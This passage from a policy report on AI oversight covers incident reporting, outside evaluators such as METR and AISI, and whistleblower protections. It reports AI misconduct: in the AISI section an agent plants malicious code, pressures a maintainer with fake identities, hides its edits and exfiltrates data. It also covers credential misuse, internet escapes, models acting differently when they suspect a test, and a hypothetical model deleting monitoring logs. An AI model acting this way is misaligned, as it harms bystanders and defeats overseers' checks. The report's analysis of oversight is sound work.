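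The figure is weaker evidence about deaths. At the average American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary driving over the distance it covers would cause only about three. As with Tesla's record in the Netherlands, that is too few to prove much.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

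None of these events would appear in a count of injury crashes, even if they happened every day. They showed that the cars did not reliably recognise or obey road closures. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one makes this mistake, others may make it at the same closure, and construction workers may be standing behind the barrier. The state therefore had reason to act before it knew how often the mistake occurred.

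The freeway events cannot show whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall, because nobody has published the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, and people also drive into roadworks. The crash analysis provides little evidence about freeways, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025, so most of its 270 million miles were probably on other roads. A regulator could reasonably accept the 82 per cent as evidence about city driving and still keep the cars off freeways until Waymo fixed the fault.

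### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

A regulator with two incomplete lists of incidents can use the overlap between them to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose firms report 60 incidents in a year and a public database lists 40 incidents of the same kind. Twelve appear on both lists. The firms' reports therefore include 12 of the database's 40 incidents, or 30 per cent. If they also include 30 per cent of all incidents, the total is:

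60 ÷ 0.30 = (60 × 40) ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, which leaves 112 of the estimated 200 on neither list. With only 12 incidents on both lists, chance alone makes the estimated total imprecise, and a standard margin of error gives a range of about 120 to 270.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely to appear on the other. This is often false. A dramatic failure attracts journalists, and it is also hard for a firm to leave unreported. The following invented industry produces the same two lists, but it has far more incidents:

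| Kind of incident | True number | In firms' reports | In the database | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Obscure | 400 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 440 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The regulator would again calculate 200 incidents when there were 440. Estimating each kind separately would give the correct total here, because (20 × 20) ÷ 10 gives 40 and (40 × 20) ÷ 2 gives 400. But the second estimate depends on an overlap of just two incidents. If one more had happened to appear on both lists, that estimate would have dropped to 267.

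The estimate can also be too high. Firms might mostly report failures inside their own systems while journalists mostly cover harm to the public, so the lists would overlap very little. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If confidential reports lack the names and dates needed to recognise six of the twelve shared incidents, the estimated total doubles to 400.

Comparing lists cannot count incidents that have no chance of appearing on either one, such as an error that nobody has noticed. When journalists and firms are drawn to the same events, the estimate is best read as a minimum, which is still useful to a regulator that might otherwise treat 88 as the total.

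Outsiders cannot yet do this calculation for California because they cannot see the state's reports. The state could do it privately and publish only the result. More lists would also help. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

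### Blame-free reports or penalties

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what air traffic control had cleared them to do. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

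The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on such warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. The aviation regulator will generally waive the penalty for breaking a rule if the pilot reports the breach within ten days, it was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years.

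The argument for this approach, as for sandboxes, is that people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. A near-miss usually leaves no wreckage, so a regulator may hear about it only from those involved. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, far more than any inspector could discover. NASA warns that these reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people file them voluntarily.

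There is also a strong case for penalties. A company that faces no consequences may leave a known fault unfixed to save money, or use a confidential report to claim that it has dealt with the matter. Victims also have a right to know who harmed them. A duty to report has little effect if nobody is punished for ignoring it, as the Cruise case suggests. California's maximum fine of $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the law's stricter duties. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

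Much of this disagreement disappears if regulators impose heavy fines for concealing an incident, such as an agent's escape, but none for an incident reported on time. However, a company might promptly report that it had ignored a warning for months, and immunity would then protect the conduct that regulators most want to deter. US aviation deals with this by excluding accidents and crimes from its protection. Operators must report accidents separately, to a different body.

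OpenAI's experience may discourage other companies from reporting incidents. It described the Hugging Face breach voluntarily, then received a subpoena and a lawsuit. Arnold and Llerena warn that, while most reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that do not. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent, and the state's allegations concern OpenAI's security rather than its disclosure. But a company whose agents had broken into an abandoned website, where the owner might never notice, could easily but wrongly conclude from OpenAI's case that it should stay silent.

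In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that has disclosed its failures has good reason to want its rivals to disclose theirs. Arnold and Llerena would require firms to report surprising or dangerous behaviour even when it has hurt nobody. To limit the burden, a firm could send a brief notice at first and the details after it had contained the problem. Less serious cases could wait for a regular summary.

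Aviation's reporting system would need changes before it suited AI. It protects individual pilots, whereas the AI laws mainly put the duty to report on companies. Engineers who report a near-miss may fear their employer more than a regulator, and waiving a fine would not protect them from being fired. Anonymity is also harder to provide. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but so few companies build the most advanced models that a report about an unreleased model and 700 escaped agents would identify its source. A government safety institute that tests models but cannot punish anyone could take NASA's role. It could publish the method of escape while withholding the date, the scale and the model's name.

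## Testing by adversarial evaluators

Regulators who rely on incident reports learn of a failure only after it has happened and been noticed. Adversarial evaluators try to find failures first. They are testers outside the firm who set out to make a system fail and who choose at least some of the tests. The Michigan researchers who found that Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases did something similar, using hospital records they already had. Anyone who wants to test an unreleased AI model has to get it from the developer, on terms that affect what the public eventually learns.

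### The terms of a test

Suppose a lender invites a university team to look for unfair decisions by its AI. The team picks its own test applications, but the lender gives it only the mortgage model, not the older one it uses for small loans. The lender pays the team's salaries, may remove confidential passages from its report, and can end the project at a week's notice. Even if every result the team publishes is accurate, the regulator would learn nothing about the small-loan model, and would not know what the lender had cut unless the team was free to mention the cuts.

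An evaluator's independence depends on who picks the tests, how much access the evaluator has, who pays, who may publish the results, and whether the firm can cancel the evaluation. The arrangements below are ordered from most to least control by the firm.

| Arrangement | Who picks the tests | Access | Who pays | Who may publish | Can the firm withdraw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited testing | The evaluator, within what the firm offers | Whatever the firm grants | Often donors | The evaluator, usually after the firm removes secrets | Yes |
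| Contracted audit | The contract or a published standard settles it | Set by the contract | The firm | Depends on the contract | Yes, unless a law requires the audit |
| Government testing | Officials | Agreed with the firm, or ordered by law | Taxpayers | The government | Yes, if the scheme is voluntary |
| Covert check | The regulator | The same as any customer's | Taxpayers | The regulator | No, because it does not know |

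Covert checks are the most independent but often not the most informative, because a regulator posing as a customer sees only a chatbot's answers. In a pilot in early 2026, by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models produce while working through a problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it identifies, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Because the pilot covered only companies that agreed to take part, it provides little evidence about other developers.

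Evaluators also choose what to study, and most of those with access to advanced models study catastrophic risks. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the first government safety institutes specialised too narrowly and might neglect fairness and bias. A regulator of lenders therefore cannot assume that the models its firms use have been tested for the failures it worries about.

### METR at Anthropic

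In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. METR had read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a much smaller speedup, such as a factor of 1.3.

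The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, a filing for US securities regulators, that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not prove that METR changed the company's mind.

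METR published its own estimate of the acceleration on the same day as the review. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by a speed near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

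Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The margin of error, 1.5 to 2.8, covered only uncertainty in the models' scores. Other analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

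Readers who find that range too wide to be useful can't see most of the other evidence that persuaded METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what was holding research back. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. His argument is plausible, since a rival would learn a lot from a list of what had worked. But while a regulator entitled to read the full version could tell whether every redaction was made for that reason, outsiders cannot.

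METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. The cancellation shows that a company can end one line of inquiry while the rest of an evaluation continues, but it is not evidence of a bad result, because METR had not yet reached any conclusion. If METR had not disclosed the cancellation, outsiders would not have known about the check, just as they do not learn about a failed pilot that is left out of a showcase.

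### Whether invited evaluators are independent enough

Anthropic widened METR's access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as "employee-like", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six evaluators equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes reports that it can require redactions. These accounts can both be true. In the November assessment, METR published its conclusion, but Anthropic removed much of the support for it.

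*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before the assessment appeared, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

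In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report at the company's invitation and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. An evaluator under a company's control would probably not have published these findings. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has softened anything it wrote for that reason.

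Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some banking regulators station inside banks. A bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. Embedded evaluators also need employees to feel free to speak to them, and whether employees could speak freely was disputed at OpenAI in October.

### Paying the auditor

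METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mainly to analyse data. Accenture, a consulting firm, will be paid. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. For comparison, Araujo and colleagues put the funding of Britain's safety institute, as of 2024, at about £100 million until 2030.

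Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also said pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but its evaluation unit may worry more about the loss. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

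An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much harm a paying client can do. Factories there had to have their pollution measured by private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial covering 473 factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had a second team recheck some of the readings. Later it also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in that group became about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories polluted less.

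The researchers introduced the changes together, so the result does not show which mattered most. AI regulators could copy all of them except perhaps the rechecking. A second team can measure a chimney's smoke again, but two evaluators may disagree about whether an AI model is safe even if both did good work.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

In July 2026, AISI was comparing two of the simulated company networks it uses to test AI agents' hacking. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. To find the limits of the models' hacking skill, it gave them internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. Both choices were common among evaluators.

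AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged the proposal in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

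AISI then searched all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took two of these actions in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). That percentage is not a reliable failure rate, because some runs influenced others. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each, which is too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 28 per cent for any one model.

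AISI was partly at fault. In several runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave real people alone. But some agents misbehaved even when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and warned that it could not say how likely such behaviour was in ordinary use.

Anthropic first said that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about how to evaluate such agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This response directed attention to the test as much as to the model. After studying the incident, however, the company called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

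AISI's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), makes it harder to explain the episode as a misunderstanding. When researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful.

No firm would have put this episode in a demonstration, and AISI came across the deception without looking for it, while measuring hacking skill. The first sign was a general security alert about unusual traffic, and AISI learned the extent of the misconduct only by searching the records of all the runs afterwards. An official who watched one successful run would probably have seen only a very capable model.

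Outside testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Claude models reached the open internet in four incidents that Anthropic traced to cyber security tests built by one outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access and is introducing live monitoring of its tests. It also said it intended to have METR conduct an outside review of the incident.

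### When the model suspects a test

A firm can influence an evaluation through the access it grants, and the model may influence it too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can make a clean result far less informative.

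Suppose an evaluator runs a model through 1,000 scenarios and sees no misconduct. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of misconduct is below about 0.3 per cent in situations like those. Now suppose the model suspects a test in 960 of the scenarios and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and from 40 clean results the evaluator cannot rule out a misconduct rate of 7 per cent in such cases, which is more than 20 times the earlier limit.

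That is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not have concluded that it is, and may behave well for other reasons. But a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the 40 may not all be unsuspecting.

If a model behaves more cautiously when it suspects a test, improvements in its scores are hard to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that in one set of Anthropic's tests the new model used files or credentials from outside its permitted area in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Compared with other recent Claude models, it also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested. A fall that large is unlikely to come entirely from better guessing about when it is being tested, but the scores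 alone don't show how much comes from better conduct and how much from greater caution under observation.

Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. An agent that takes a hacking exercise for a game may do things it would refuse to do to real people. AISI could not determine how far Mythos 5 believed it was in a fictional scenario during the July test. In the replay, the model attacked even after researchers told it that the target was real. This makes the replay more informative than another ordinary run would have been, although the model may not have believed them. Given this uncertainty, a failed test is generally more useful than a passed one, because it at least proves that the model is capable of the conduct.

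Models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Evaluators can reduce this problem by building scenarios from records of real work, and by comparing a model's behavior in runs of the same scenario where it does and doesn't mention being tested. They should also publish how often the model mentions it, because finding no failures in 1,000 scenarios is much less impressive if the model suspected a test in 960 of them.

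Car regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test, from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The cars had passed in the laboratory, but researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary roads and found that one model emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Both problems have a similar remedy, which is to check what happens in normal use.

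### Covert checks

Financial regulators already know how to test firms undercover. In 2012 the Financial Services Authority, the FCA's predecessor, sent people posing as customers to ask for investment advice at six banks and building societies. *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) reports that in 11 per cent of 231 visits the adviser recommended something unsuitable. In another 15 per cent the adviser asked too few questions to know whether the recommendation was suitable.

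The same method would work on a bank's chatbot and cost less. A regulator could open accounts at 20 banks and have each account ask about missed payments in the words that worried customers use, spelling mistakes included. The banks would not choose the questions or the day. Officials would have to spread the conversations out, since 500 similar messages from one new account would look like a test to the bank's staff, and perhaps to the chatbot.

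Covert checks have limits. A regulator may need legal authority to apply for a loan under a false name, and it can't pose as a customer for a model that isn't on sale. It also sees only the answers, not their causes. A sensible regulator might therefore use covert checks to find out whether a problem exists, then use its powers over the firm to find out why.

### The duties now arriving

Until recently, outside evaluators could rarely test advanced AI unless its developer invited them. Three American measures may change that, though none yet gives the public an independent view of every major developer.

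| Measure | What it provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Compliance is voluntary, and the audits have no completion date |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers undergo an independent audit every year | The duty starts only in 2028 |
| Federal pre-release access | The government may examine top models for up to 30 days before release | The public knows little about the tests or their results |

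The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by the same date they must also form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, on 31 January. An auditor hired in December may therefore start work before the company has set the standards it will be audited against. Each company must also find its own auditor quickly, an arrangement closer to Gujarat's old system than to its reformed one.

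Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require such audits. A company cannot cancel a legally required audit when it expects bad results, and annual audits would let readers compare one year with the next. The requirement takes effect in more than a year, which gives the government enough time to decide who may audit, what auditors must see and how much they must publish. The Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and others recommends that California strengthen its own supply of capable evaluators.

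Federal access is based on the June 2026 executive order under which OpenAI agreed to government reviews. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but events that month made the reviews look not entirely voluntary. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. Such pressure may get officials better access than requests alone would.

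Government testing of an AI model does little for anyone but the officials involved if the details stay secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose details of its framework. If a model goes on sale after a government review, customers and foreign regulators cannot tell whether it passed demanding tests, failed some and was released anyway, or was barely tested. They should give the review little weight until they know which tests officials ran and what would have counted as failure.

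### Objections from firms, and protection for testers

Firms have reasonable worries about giving outsiders access, most often about trade secrets. METR's experience suggests a workable compromise. A company can withhold details from the public if it shows them to an evaluator, lets the evaluator disclose that something is missing, and gives a regulator the full version on request. The arrangement at Anthropic met the first two conditions.

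Security is a more difficult objection, because an evaluator that works with several developers would be an attractive target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, once trying to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. If evaluators work on the developer's own equipment, there are fewer copies to steal, but the evaluators become more dependent on the developer.

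The cost objection is weak for the largest companies. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took roughly half of one person's working year, plus the time of the staff it interviewed. A ten-person company that sells a chatbot to dentists would struggle to support an audit of that size. For such firms, a regulator could rely on covert checks, which cost the firm nothing, and reserve full audits for products that can do serious harm.

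Some of the most independent testers have no agreement with the firm. A researcher who sends a chatbot thousands of hostile questions may breach its terms of service and lose access, or fear a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue testers or suspend their accounts if they work in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The paper argues that official access programmes are no substitute, partly because companies choose who gets in.

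A company's promise not to take legal action against outside testers is easier to obtain than a new law but also easier to withdraw. Good-faith security researchers have had firmer protection from US prosecutors since 2022, when the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging them under the main federal hacking statute. Companies can still sue them, however, and it is doubtful that showing a chatbot treats women's loan questions differently counts as security research. Legislators could settle the matter by explicitly protecting tests for bias and dangerous behaviour.

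Companies reply that criminals would claim to be researchers. A law could deal with this by protecting certain conduct instead of certain people. If a tester found that a bank's chatbot revealed another customer's balance, the law might protect the tester only if they stopped at the first account, deleted the data, told the bank promptly and gave it a fixed time to fix the fault before publishing. A thief would be unlikely to do any of that. The law should not protect harm to bystanders, even when the tester means well. AISI meant well in July, and its agents still attacked someone else's software.

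## Hearing from whistleblowers

An outside tester can examine the AI system a firm hands over, but may never learn that the firm ran its own test, disliked the result and stopped. Someone who ran that test may become a whistleblower, a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public. Insiders can describe abandoned tests and suppressed findings, and compare what the firm told officials with what its staff knew at the time. California's DMV would have learned more from a call by any of the Cruise employees who already knew about the dragging than it did from the nine-pane video.

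### The Meta researchers

On 9 September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on the safety of children using its virtual reality headsets. Sattizahn had worked there from 2018 to 2024 and Savage from 2019 to 2023. They were among six current and former employees who supplied sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

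*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) alleges that Meta's lawyers vetted research plans, halted studies and had findings softened or erased. In one of Sattizahn's surveys, 44 per cent of VR users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks. Much of it was rudeness, which 39 per cent reported, but 14 per cent reported physical sexual advances. He says Meta removed questions about psychological harm from his later research because it considered the answers too risky to have.

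If that is true, Meta could have honestly told an official who later asked for its latest figures on psychological harm that it had none. Insiders seldom know about failures that nobody has measured, but they may know that the firm decided not to measure them.

Savage wrote in *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) that she could not say what percentage of children were harmed in VR because Meta had not allowed her to study it. When a senator pressed her on how common the problem was, she estimated that any child in a VR social space would come across something very inappropriate. Her estimate is the impression of someone who knew the product well, but it deserves less weight than a survey would, even if Meta was to blame for the lack of one.

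Sattizahn also claimed that his work contradicted what Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told Congress, because it let the company estimate how often people were harmed on Facebook Marketplace. In one study, 9 per cent of users reported a negative experience in the past month. Sattizahn applied this rate to roughly one billion shoppers and estimated that 90 million people had such an experience each month. His estimate assumes that the people surveyed were representative of all shoppers.

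Meta called the claims "nonsense". According to Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025), the company said the claims rested on selectively leaked documents. It also said it had never imposed a blanket ban on research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects including youth safety and well-being since the start of 2022. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) replied that the six whistleblowers had never alleged a blanket ban and had carried out many of those studies themselves.

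The number of studies Meta approved doesn't show how many it refused, or which questions it removed from the studies it approved. But Meta had a point about selection, because whistleblowers choose their documents much as firms choose their demonstrations, and even thousands of pages are a small part of what a company of Meta's size produces.

Regulators who receive leaked examples should also obtain the rest of the company's records. *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, announced that senators had asked Zuckerberg for all internal research on safety risks and on users under 13, and for Meta's procedures for reviewing research proposals. A full log of proposals, including those Meta rejected or altered, would show whether the leaked examples were typical.

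### Dangers that break no rule

Suppose an engineer finds that an AI model under development sometimes deletes the logs that its developer uses to monitor it. This could be dangerous, but probably no statute forbids it. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law, so the engineer might not be protected for reporting the problem.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects only reports of legal violations, while New York's also protects reports of serious danger to the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that a federal law protects warnings of "substantial and specific" danger, but only when government employees make them.

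In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap and objected to broad confidentiality agreements in an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". One of the thirteen, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI dropped the demand after press coverage.

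Legislators can directly protect employees who warn of danger, or they can make a firm's safety promises legally binding, so that an employee who reports a broken promise is reporting a breach of the law. California's SB 53 does some of both. It requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI concludes that the law protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties to the authorities. That could include an employee who reports that a company has published a misleading account of its model's dangers.

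When an employee reports a danger that involves no rule violation, SB 53 protects them only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger is that large, but few engineers could tell whether an unfamiliar fault might hurt 30 people or 300.

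### California, the EU and the Senate bill

The European Commission opened a reporting tool for its AI Office on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to an AI developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act. The tool covers only breaches, but ignoring a danger may be one, because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks.

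The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill introduced by Republican Chuck Grassley, would go further. It would protect people who report a firm's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, without requiring that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths.

| | SB 53 (California) | EU AI Office tool | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
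| Who has protection | Employees, but only safety staff for danger that breaks no rule | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of law and catastrophic danger | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, unaddressed danger, and security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI |
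| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can act | The AI Office | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues who can act |
| Anonymity | Inside large developers only | Yes, with encrypted replies | No provision |
| Remedies for retaliation | Damages, court orders and legal fees, plus fines of up to $10,000 | Set by each country under the EU's Whistleblower Directive | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
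| Status | In force since January 2026 | Open since November 2025, with legal protection since August 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 and still in committee in June 2026 |

California's bill originally covered contractors too, but late changes removed them, according to a California Assembly analysis. This matters because AI companies often use contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. The EU's protection is broader as written, but it works through the laws of member states, so it might do little for an engineer in San Francisco who used the tool and then lost their job.

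Legisletter's *S. 1792* records no action on the Senate bill in the year after its referral to committee. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the Senate bill's best chance of a vote.

### A channel that works

Suppose an engineer at a lender knows that the firm tried its AI on 5,000 old loan applications and found that it rejected far too many good applicants from poor districts. The firm abandoned the test and then showed the regulator a different, more flattering one. A good reporting channel would take the engineer through these steps:

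1. **Whom to tell.** The regulator advertises a single contact point, staffed by people who understand AI. It accepts reports whether or not the engineer has told a manager first.
2. **What to disclose.** The engineer may describe the test and hand over records of it, whatever the employment contract says. Customers' names and the model's code are unnecessary, so they stay behind.
3. **Anonymity.** The engineer receives a case number and an encrypted mailbox, so officials can ask questions without learning a name.
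4. **Protection.** If the firm dismisses the engineer afterwards, it has to prove that it would have done so anyway.
5. **Investigation.** The regulator acknowledges the report, makes sure that the firm keeps its records, and checks the claim.
6. **Feedback.** By a fixed date, the regulator tells the engineer what it has done. The EU's directive generally requires an acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months.

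Keeping the whistleblower anonymous is the weakest step. If only six people saw the test results and one of them had objected in a meeting, the firm could work out who reported it without being told. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly stop companies from trying to identify an internal whistleblower.

Whistleblowers' protection depends heavily on who has to prove what. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. An employee can rarely prove an employer's motive. Under SB 53, as published by FindLaw, the employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it had legitimate, independent reasons.

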